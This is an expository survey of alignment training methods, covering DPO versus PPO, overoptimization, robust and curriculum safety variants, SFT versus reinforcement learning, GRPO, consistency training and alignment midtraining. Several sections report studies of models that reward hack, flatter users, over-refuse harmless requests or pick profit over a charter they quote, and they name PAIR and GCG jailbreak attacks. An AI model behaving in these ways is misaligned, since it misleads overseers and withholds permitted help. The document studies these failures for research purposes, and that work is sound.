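Xu and colleagues give a very small example of the problem. A model has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. The data set holds a single comparison, in which someone preferred A to B. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{a}{0.5}-\beta\log\frac{b}{0.5}\right)=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

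C does not appear in this formula. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not. The sensible policy (1, 0, 0) therefore minimizes the loss, but so does (0.1, 0, 0.9), which answers with C nine times out of ten even though no comparison includes C and the reference model never produces it.

PPO can't end up there because its KL penalty would be infinite for C, whereas the DPO loss doesn't penalize C directly. Xu and colleagues also prove more generally that any policy PPO could reach by fully optimizing a reward model fitted to the data also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimizes the DPO loss.

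The example depends on C having a probability of exactly zero, but real language models give every response some probability. Suppose the reference model gives C 0.001 and splits the rest evenly between A and B. With β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum makes C as probable as A once the reward model scores C higher by 0.1 × log 499.5, or 0.62. That gap corresponds to people preferring C only 65% of the time. The reward model has learned nothing about C either, so it could easily make an error this large. With real models, then, the KL penalty gives PPO only partial protection against unfamiliar responses.

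### Does training end up there?

The argument so far concerns which policies minimize the loss. But training starts at the reference model and follows one path, which may never come near the bad policies.

In the simplest case, the policy stores a separate number for each of the three responses, A, B and C, and converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax, as a language model does with its tokens. The loss depends only on the difference between A's number and B's, so each training step raises A's number, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. If A's and B's numbers start equal, C's probability can only fall, and the three probabilities approach (1, 0, 0).

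A neural network uses the same weights for all responses, so a training step that makes one response less likely can make another more likely. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses, using comparisons that covered only some of the responses to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but the KL penalty limited the effect, and PPO learned the optimal policy.

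*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a second toy experiment. Two members of the team had also worked on the original DPO paper. The team trained a small recurrent network to choose one of three actions at each step, much as a language model chooses tokens. The network first imitated one preferred sequence and then trained on a single comparison between that sequence and another. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the sequences in the comparison became less likely.

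Training can therefore reach the bad policies, at least in small networks. Neither experiment shows how often this happens in a full-sized language model. If it does happen there, it would help explain why DPO improved so much in the SafeRLHF experiments when its reference model had first been trained on responses from the same data set.

### Which of the two models is too weak

Even unlimited data would not make the two methods equal if one of the networks were too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, studied this with a model class, meaning the set of all functions that a given network can represent with any choice of weights. A reward model class is adequate if it contains the true reward, and a policy class is adequate if it contains the optimal policy. The score is the true reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited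 comparisons and perfect optimization, there are four cases:

| | Reward model class adequate | Reward model class too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class adequate** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF does no better and sometimes worse |
| **Policy class too weak** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO does no better and sometimes worse | Either can win |

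One example covers both cases in which a single class is too weak. Suppose A and B each have a true reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0. The reference model assigns each a probability of one third, and β = 0.1. People are then indifferent between A and B and prefer either to C.

Suppose first that the policy is limited, so that C's log-probability must lie halfway between A's and B's. Raising A above C then pushes B below C. The comparisons favor A and B equally, so the DPO loss is lowest when all three responses are equally likely. A third of the answers are still C, and the policy scores 0.67. RLHF has learned the true reward and can move almost all the probability to A. This makes B less likely, although it was just as good, but it also makes C less likely, and the score rises to 0.89.

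Suppose the same limit applies to the reward model instead, so that its score for C must be the average of its scores for A and B. The same conflicting pressures make it give all three responses the same score, so RLHF stays at the reference model and scores 0.67. DPO has no reward model, so the limit doesn't affect it. It reduces the probability of C to about 0.002% and scores 0.96.

When the policy class and the reward model class are both too weak, the result depends on how they compare. DPO's policy implies a reward, β log(π/π_ref). If the reward model can represent exactly the rewards the policy can imply, RLHF and DPO tie, although online DPO can beat both in some settings. If one class can represent more than the other, either method can win, and Shi and colleagues construct examples of both. In every case, the method that has learned the better reward wins. When only the policy class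 is too weak, online DPO can't close the gap with RLHF.

It is hard to tell which case a real system falls into. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to choose each token according to how well the rest of the response is likely to turn out, which depends on both the reward and the reference model. The policy's function is harder to represent, so if the two networks are the same size, the policy is more likely to be the weak one, which favors RLHF. But developers often make the reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues mention a 6-billion-parameter reward model used with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Nobody can check directly whether a network could represent the true reward, so the four cases are more useful for explaining results afterwards than for predicting them. For example, they fit the earlier result that PPO's lead over DPO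 on Llama 3 doubled when Ivison and colleagues gave PPO a larger reward model.

Shi and colleagues also ran experiments on GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters, using another GPT-2 model as the true reward. When they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF beat online DPO. When they weakened the reward model by training only its last layers, online DPO won. Online DPO also won with both restrictions, and they attribute this to the reward model being the weaker of the two. The results match the theory, but they come from one small model and don't include ordinary DPO.

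### How many comparisons each method needs

With limited data, a reward model can have an advantage even if both networks are adequate. Suppose the true reward depends on only k of the d features that the networks compute from a response. Reward model training can find those k features and ignore the rest, but DPO training can't, because DPO's target for each token also includes the expected value of the tokens that follow. That value mixes the reward with the reference model's probabilities and can depend on nearly all d features.

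Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens. They measure the average squared difference between the learned and true reward gaps over the n pairs in the data. This error is of order k log d / n for a reward model that uses the sparsity, and of order d / n for DPO. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so DPO has roughly 14 times the error, or needs roughly 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error. The bounds leave out constant factors, so the true ratio could be quite different.

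The ratio also shrinks if the reward is less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that an effective reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. At d = 1,000, k would then be 42 to 75, and the ratio would fall to between 3.4 and 1.9.

The advantage over DPO has been proved only for a method that is impractical to run. That method, which has the k log d / n bound, limits the number of features directly. Doing this exactly means searching through sets of features, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. For a method that is practical to run, the guaranteed error is of order √(k log d / n), which falls more slowly as data accumulate. The proof that DPO can't beat d/n applies only when n is at least about d², or a million comparisons in this example. At that point the practical method's bound is about 0.008 and DPO's is 0.001, though the practical method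 may do better than its guarantee.

The experiments are more encouraging for reward models. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, using ordinary training for both the reward model and DPO. The reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found that it overoptimizes too. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three losses that all depend on u, the gap inside σ in the DPO loss. DPO uses −log σ(u), which keeps falling as u grows. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − u), which stops falling when u reaches 1. IPO uses (u − 1)², which falls until u reaches 1 and then rises. The researchers ran each loss with seven values of β and used GPT-4 to measure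 how often the model's summary was better than the human-written one in the data set.

For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, models did best about a quarter of the way through one pass over the data and then got worse. The 1B models overoptimized almost immediately, and the 6.9B models were less prone to it. IPO was the most resistant and showed little or no overoptimization at 6.9B, so a small change to the loss helped without adding another model.

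A formula from earlier work on RLHF also fitted the curves:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here R is the win rate, and a and b are fitted constants. R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls beyond that point. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the formula is weak evidence that the two kinds of overoptimization have the same cause.

Stopping training at the peak would avoid the decline, but here too the loss was a poor guide to when to stop, as was the model's accuracy at ranking pairs. Penalizing long answers didn't solve the problem either.

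The study showed that overoptimization still occurred without an explicit reward model. It did not test PPO alongside the other methods, so it can't show whether DPO overoptimizes more or less than RLHF. It also relied on GPT-4 to judge quality and used models that are now old and small.

### Training on the worst-case data

Researchers have since tried to make DPO more robust by adding to it. In the three examples below, the authors tested their own methods against DPO and its variants but not against PPO.

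Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address shifts in what people prefer. Standard DPO minimizes the average loss on the training data. Their two versions, WDPO and KLDPO, minimize the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the training data. WDPO measures this distance by how far the examples would have to move (the Wasserstein distance), and KLDPO uses KL divergence.

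In practice, KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with a high loss. A pair's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), so at τ = 0.1 a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's counts 2.7 times as much. WDPO adds a penalty for losses that change sharply when the input changes slightly. Their theoretical guarantees are weaker than DPO's. With n data points, the proven bound on the error in the policy's parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. It is still unknown whether a better analysis could close this gap.

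The researchers trained Llama models on preferences from a reward model and tested them on a public set of benchmarks that differ from the training task. KLDPO improved instruction following at all three model sizes, but the other results were mixed:

| Model and method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MUSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
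| 3B, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 3B, KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

*Higher is better. The 8B comparison leaves out WDPO because of its computing cost.*

The large gain in mathematics at 8B may come partly from a DPO run that went badly, since DPO's 8B model scored lower than its 3B model. These benchmarks measure general ability, whereas the method is meant to handle changing preferences. A more direct test used GPT-2 and preferences that mixed fear and anger. DPO did best when the test mixture was nearly the same as in training and did worse as the mixture moved toward anger, while both robust versions stayed steady.

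### Making safety less sensitive to small weight changes

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShaPO, which looks for the worst case in the model's weights instead of its data. A simple classifier finds the direction in the model's internal activations that best separates safe from unsafe responses. ShaPO then selects the 1% of neurons that align most closely with this direction. At regular intervals during training, it shifts their weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original model. This is meant to keep the model safe even if its weights change slightly. One version, ShaPO-R, adds back a pretrained reward model.

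The headline results are large. On four sets of harmful requests outside the training data, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 22.85% of the time after DPO and 0.70% after ShaPO-R, averaged over two automatic judges. But the strongest baseline, Dr.DPO, was already down to 2.09%. Dr.DPO is an earlier variant designed to cope with noisy preference data, and it needs no reward model. The separate tests of each part show where the improvement came from:

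| Added to the method | Starting from DPO | Starting from Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.78% | 3.72% |
| Weight shifts only | 26.31% | – |
| Reward model only | 17.33% | 2.25% |
| Both | 15.98% | 1.30% |

*Unsafe answers on the four out-of-distribution sets, according to one of the two judges.*

Switching from DPO to Dr.DPO made by far the biggest difference. Putting a reward model back into plain DPO cut unsafe answers by 11.5 percentage points, while adding the weight shifts instead cut them by only 2.5. Adding more parts helped, but most of the improvement was available without them.

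Yang and colleagues also flipped up to 40% of the training labels, and ShaPO-R held up best. It had the advantage of a reward model, which the other methods lacked. The reward model had been trained separately, so the flipped labels did not affect it.

### Changing the order of the data

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) leaves the DPO loss unchanged and adds training stages. Its method, Staged-Competence, first ranks the preference pairs by difficulty. The untrained model answers each prompt, and a small text encoder measures whether the answer is closer to the safe response or the unsafe one. Pairs count as easy if the model's answer resembles the safe response. The method then sorts the pairs into three groups of increasing difficulty and trains on one group at a time, gradually adding harder pairs within each group. After each stage, the current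 policy becomes the new reference model.

The tests used versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi-1.5 9B from which others had removed the built-in safety training. Averaged over the three models and three training runs of each, Staged-Competence gave harmful answers to unfamiliar requests 13.6 percentage points less often than standard DPO, and five jailbreak attacks succeeded against it 16.5 points less often. The baselines also included three simpler curricula. Every method trained for the same number of steps, except that Staged-Competence took slightly fewer on Yi, so the more elaborate method didn't have the advantage of longer training.

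Some of the attacks adapted to the target. In one, a language model kept rewriting the prompt after seeing the target's answers. Another used the target's output probabilities to search for a suffix. A third attack reused a suffix optimized on a different model, so for the models under test it was closer to a fixed list of prompts.

Kumar and colleagues also had to clean the data first. They combined PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF and used GPT-4o-mini to check the labels. It classified 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. They kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, and used this cleaned set for the DPO baseline too. The method's gains are therefore in addition to any from cleaning, and could be different on the original data. Overoptimization still occurred. On Yi, the researchers cut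 each stage from five passes through the data to four because the longer training had begun to make the answers worse.

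## What happens when training stages and components are added or removed

Developers can also stop after SFT instead of going on to reinforcement learning, drop PPO's value head, or add a stage before fine-tuning. The evidence doesn't favor either fewer stages or components or more of them. SFT has matched reinforcement learning when its training data were good enough. Dropping the value head helped in some tests and came with unstable training in another. In one stress test, a small number of contrary examples overrode the effect of an added stage.

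### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

A common view is that reinforcement learning is worth the extra work because models trained with SFT memorize their examples, while models trained with reinforcement learning learn skills that carry over to new situations. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traces this view to Chu and colleagues, who found that SFT models did well on the training task but often failed when the instructions or observations changed. Models trained with reinforcement learning held up better, but they had gone through SFT first, so the study compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

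Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on two games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned with moves named up, down, left and right, and then had to use other names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. In General Points, the player combines four cards into an expression that equals 24. Face cards counted as 10 in training and as 5 or 7 in some of the tests. SFT models' performance with the new instructions typically rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero.

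To find out why, the researchers built a fake version of each game in which the prompt gave the new instructions but the scoring still followed the old ones. In most cases the models did about as well on the fake version as on the original, so they could still play, but they had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training. When Lin and colleagues gave each Sokoban example four random words as names for the moves, performance improved markedly on unseen names and barely changed on the original game.

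Varied prompts weren't enough for larger grids and five-card hands, where SFT on bare answers did poorly but SFT on worked reasoning transferred much better. With both varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these games. But the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on the same games, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. SFT can evidently pass on what reinforcement learning has found, but this experiment can't show that developers could skip reinforcement learning.

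The same limit applies to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, in which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem scored lower, both with solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B and with solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Solutions from the reinforcement learning model worked better than those from Qwen3-14B, and a mixture with 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best.

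Reinforcement learning also used more training text, because it generated eight attempts at each problem. When Hou and colleagues used SFT on as many correct attempts as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, the results came close to those of reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts made the results equal, perhaps because wrong solutions still contain correct steps. A mixture of the same total size, with 90% from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, did better than reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods, since larger data sets covered more of the 138 methods that a language model identified.

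Formatting may explain part of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement-trained model 45.7%, and the model that learned from Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so that last model probably didn't give its answers in a form the scoring program could read.

SFT did much worse in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026). Self-modeling is a model's ability to predict its own behavior, such as whether a given edit to a prompt would change its answer. The score measures improvement over a simple rule, so if edits change only 5% of a model's answers, always predicting "no change" scores zero despite being right 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning improved the average score of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. After SFT on the same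 data, scores collapsed on kinds of questions that were not in the training data, and later reinforcement learning did not restore them. However, reinforcement learning also trained the models on their own attempts at each question. Hou and colleagues removed that advantage by enlarging the SFT data, so the poor SFT results in Zeng and colleagues' study may be due more to the small data set than to SFT itself.

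The experiments on games and mathematics test reasoning and decision-making, not alignment. Self-modeling is closer to alignment because developers could use a model's reports about itself when auditing it, but an accurate report doesn't make the model's behavior safe. A more direct test used SFT, PPO and GRPO, which omits PPO's value head, to train models to refuse harmful requests.

### Reinforcement learning without a critic

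The value head is also known as a critic or value model. Its purpose is easiest to see in REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that is simpler than PPO. REINFORCE changes the policy's weights in the direction

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

where R is the reward for response y and b is a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect for that prompt. If b were zero and every reward positive, each update would push up the probability of whatever the policy happened to generate. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged, because

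$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. PPO's critic supplies one at every token, which can help identify the step that made a response succeed or fail. But errors in the critic's predictions distort the updates.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with an average. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt and computes the advantage of response i as

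$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

It then applies PPO's cap on each update. Suppose one response in a group of five is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right response gets an advantage of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all five are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

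Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared the three algorithms on agents that search Wikipedia before answering a question. The reward was 1 for an answer that exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5 models for 600 steps on two question sets and tested them on seven:

| Algorithm | Training | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 3B | Searches per question, 7B |
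|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Stable | 0.437 | 0.328 | 1.35 |
| PPO | Stable | 0.422 | 0.297 | 1.97 |
| GRPO | Often collapsed | 0.433 | 0.315 | 1.44 |

REINFORCE, the simplest of the three, was stable and had the highest accuracy, though its lead over GRPO at 7B was tiny. GRPO, despite its collapses, was more accurate than PPO at both sizes. PPO searched about twice for nearly every question, even when one search was enough. Xu and colleagues suggest that its critic did not penalize the unnecessary searches.

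Their explanation for GRPO's instability is less convincing. They argue that group averages are noisy in long searches and that REINFORCE avoids this noise by using no baseline. But according to their appendix, both REINFORCE and GRPO used five responses per question to estimate a baseline. The instability must come from something else, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation or the training settings, which the researchers took from different earlier projects for the two algorithms.

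PPO's stability depended on the prompt and the reward. Training collapsed when the prompt required explicit reasoning before every search, and removing that requirement raised accuracy from 0.403 to 0.422 on the 7B model. Training also became unstable with a reward that gave partial credit for overlapping words. The policy learned to avoid answering, since no answer and a wrong answer both earned zero. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for a missing search and 0.1 for a missing answer fixed this and raised accuracy from 0.391 to 0.429. The earlier ablation of PPO on code also showed that its results depend on such details.

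### Safety training without the chat template

A chat template is the fixed set of markers that software puts around a user's message to show who is speaking. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, suspected that safety training ties refusals to these markers. They trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and then sent them harmful requests with and without the template. The table shows the average share of requests that the models handled safely on three benchmarks, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that they failed to answer fully:

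| Model | Training | With template | Without template | Drop in points | Harmless requests not fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | 90.2% | 77.4% | 12.83 | 48.7% |
| | PPO | 98.2% | 80.8% | 17.41 | 79.3% |
| | GRPO | 99.9% | 93.4% | 6.54 | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SFT | 95.4% | 87.8% | 7.55 | 45.0% |
| | GRPO | 99.5% | 87.9% | 11.65 | 42.3% |
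| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 94.8% | 79.0% | 15.81 | 43.0% |
| | GRPO | 99.6% | 86.1% | 13.46 | 34.0% |

*The scores without a template are averages of the three benchmark scores that Liu and colleagues report.*

On the 7B model, GRPO lost far less safety than PPO when the template was removed. SFT also lost less than PPO, but it started lower and ended as the least safe of the three. On the 14B model, GRPO lost more than SFT, but the two ended equally safe. The size of the drop alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. Although GRPO did well on safety at 7B, the model failed to answer about three in four harmless requests properly.

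SFT and reinforcement learning also left 7B models with different weaknesses to adaptive attacks. The reinforcement-trained model resisted 96% of attacks by PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, while the SFT model resisted 70%. The SFT model did better against GCG, which uses the target model's gradients to find an adversarial suffix, resisting 92% of attacks compared with 84%. The two methods used different sets of harmful prompts, so the algorithm may not be the only cause of these differences.

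The search and safety studies appear to rank PPO and GRPO in opposite orders because they measured different things. Xu and colleagues judged stability by scores during training. Liu and colleagues measured how much a finished model's performance dropped when its input changed, and they kept whichever version did best on held-out prompts, so a later collapse would not have counted against GRPO. The search study also ranked GRPO ahead of PPO on the accuracy of the finished models.

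The tasks and settings also differed. A search agent makes several decisions before it receives a single right-or-wrong reward, and attempts at the same question can vary widely. A refusal is a single response, which GPT-4o graded. In the search study, PPO generated one response per question and GRPO five, whereas in the safety study both generated four. The safety runs also used only about 400 harmful prompts, which may have been too few to train a good critic. The safety study compared PPO and GRPO on only one model. SFT results on a smaller model varied by about four points across three random seeds, so the 11-point difference is probably real, but its size may differ elsewhere.

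Liu and colleagues then added harmless requests to the training, choosing ones with the words that most often triggered refusals. They also added a penalty that trained the model to give the same safe response when it could not attend to the template. On the 7B model with GRPO, adding only the requests cut the share of harmless requests not fully answered from 74.3% to 28.7%, but roughly doubled the drop without a template, to 12.94 points. Adding only the penalty reduced the drop to 2.64 points but left most of the excessive refusals. With both, the drop was 3.63 points and 31.0% of harmless requests were not fully answered.

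### Consistency training without selection

Consistency training fine-tunes a model to behave the same way across repeated samples or related prompts. It usually needs no human labels, because the model's own outputs serve as training examples. Some versions generate several answers to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven versions of consistency training on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some cheated on tests (reward hacking), some gave harmful advice well beyond the narrow topic of their training (emergent misalignment), and some agreed with users' wrong answers (sycophancy). A fourth group relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews. Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs and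 emergent misalignment in 72%, but it reduced sycophancy in only 25% and usually made it worse. It had no systematic effect on the fourth group.

Much of the benefit remained without the selection step. On Llama-3.1-8B, generating one answer per prompt and training on it reduced reward hacking by 17 to 22 percentage points in two of the methods, at least as much as choosing among up to 16 answers did. A separate control, greedy self-training, trained the model on answers made by picking its most likely token at each step, without scoring them. It reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Choosing the answer in which the model had the most confidence raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8.

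A short calculation explains why selection can make so little difference. If η(s) is the share of answers with score s that misbehave, then the probability that the selected answer misbehaves is

$$P(\text{selected answer misbehaves})=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{\max})\big]$$

where S_max is the highest score among the answers. Selection helps if higher-scoring answers misbehave less often, and harms if they misbehave more often. If η is flat, the selected answer is no better than a random one. Africa and Mani found mostly flat curves. In one case the share of misbehaving answers stayed between 47% and 56% from the lowest scores to the highest. They conclude that the training examples' general style and content matter more than which answer the method picks. Labels from a stronger 70B model were also less effective at reducing reward hacking than labels from the original 8B model, which resembles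 Hou and colleagues' result for SFT.

However, the simplest version, greedy self-training, lowered reward hacking by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 21.5 for a method that chose among answers from different decoding procedures, although the two averages cover different sets of models. ACT and BCT, the jailbreak defenses compared earlier, train the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. They reduced reward hacking by 55.2 and 48.5 points, respectively, but raised average sycophancy by 18.8 and 10.0 points because the models often gave sycophantic answers even without the cue.

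Consistency training also made models more compliant with harmful requests, which it was not meant to do. On a separate benchmark of such requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Adding a midtraining stage

Alignment midtraining adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model continues pretraining on documents that describe the rules it should follow or the motives it should have, in the hope that it will apply them in situations that fine-tuning doesn't cover. Pretraining data filtering instead removes unwanted material from the training data.

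Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in a fictional trading world where a model sees five ships and a route and decides which ship to send. It can choose the most profitable ship or follow a charter with seven rules. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, the largest of their models, on 190 million tokens about one of these motives, followed by general instruction training. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 92% of the time.

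Changing 164 of those decisions, or 2%, to favor the opposite motive reversed both results. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so these 164 were the only ones in fine-tuning that favored one motive over the other. The paper gives their total length as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, but either figure is less than a two-thousandth of the midtraining data.

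After the conflicting examples, the charter model was much more sensitive to price and followed the charter less often as the cost of doing so rose. Asking the model about its values would not have revealed this change, because it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Midtraining was also weak at teaching rules that fine-tuning left out. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of five of the seven rules and tested them on the other two. Midtraining on the full charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% on Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. These results come from an invented setting and a short version of instruction training, and the researchers caution that AI companies may use more effective methods.

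Another experiment used a different model, Gemma 4 26B, and replaced the last stage of SFT with reinforcement learning. Midtraining on the charter had raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT, but raised it by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the most profitable ship anyway.

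## Best-of-n sampling as the minimal baseline

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference model. It never trains the policy, so n is its only setting. This makes it a natural baseline for PPO. If PPO can't beat it with the same reward model, training's only benefit is that each answer takes less compute to generate. Best-of-n can still overoptimize an imperfect reward model, so the quality of the returned response can rise with n and then fall.

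### What selection does to the probabilities

Take one prompt, and let q be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given response y. If y is one of the n draws, it wins when the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could be y, so its probability density becomes

$$\pi_n(y|x)=n\,q^{\,n-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$$

as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write it. At n = 16, the highest-scoring responses become 16 times as probable as before, and a response with a median score becomes about 2,000 times less probable. Responses above roughly the 83rd percentile gain probability and the rest lose it.

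The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of log(n qⁿ⁻¹) over the returned responses. For those responses, log q averages −1/n, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this is log 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). For n = 128 it is 3.86 nats, so sampling eight times as many responses adds only about two nats.

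The derivation assumes that no two responses have the same score. A language model can produce the same response twice, so the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. The gap is usually tiny, because any particular long response is very improbable, but it can be large for short answers. If the model outputs only "yes" or "no", each half the time, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

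The density also shows that no response can become more than n times as probable as it was under the reference model. RLHF has no such cap, because its optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. With β = 0.1, scoring one point higher than another response multiplies a response's probability relative to the other by about 22,000. A rare response with an extremely high score can therefore dominate a trained policy's output, while best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times as often as the reference model does.

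### The best win rate for a given distance

Gui and colleagues asked how good this trade is. They measured success by the win rate, the probability that the returned response is better than a single ordinary response from the reference model. If the reward model ranks responses correctly, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), because the single response and the n candidates are n + 1 draws from the same model, and the single response is the best of them with probability 1/(n + 1). The win rate is 94.1% for n = 16 and 99.2% for n = 128.

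They then derived the policy with the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,c\,q}$$

where a larger c allows a larger divergence. This is the RLHF optimum with the percentile q in place of the reward. Best-of-n uses a power of q instead of an exponential, but the two curves are almost the same shape near q = 1, where most of the returned responses lie. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy about 67.6%. At n = 16 it is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

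This result supports best-of-n only under strong assumptions. The reward model that picks the response must agree with whoever judges that response, so the proof doesn't cover reward model errors. KL divergence must also be a good measure of unwanted change, and Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that the estimated divergence did not reflect. Finally, a win rate measures how often a response is better but not how much better it is.

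The remaining drawback is that best-of-n must generate n responses for every answer. Gui and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a model to imitate best-of-n. Fine-tuning on the winning responses alone barely improved on the reference model. Their method, BoNBoN, also trains on the contrast between the best and worst of the n responses, and it came much closer to best-of-n in a dialogue test with n = 8. The trained model generates only one response per answer, but BoNBoN brings back a training run, a two-part loss and the settings that go with them.

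### How a few wrong scores spoil the choice

Suppose the reward model ranks 99% of responses correctly but gives the top score to the other 1%, which are in fact the worst. Best-of-n returns one of these bad responses whenever at least one is among the n draws, which happens with probability

$$1-0.99^{\,n}$$

If 1% of a language model's responses are bad ones that the reward model scores highly, the chance that at least one appears among n independent responses is 15% for n = 16 and 72% for n = 128. Drawing more responses gives the reward model more good ones to choose from, but also more chances to choose a bad one by mistake.

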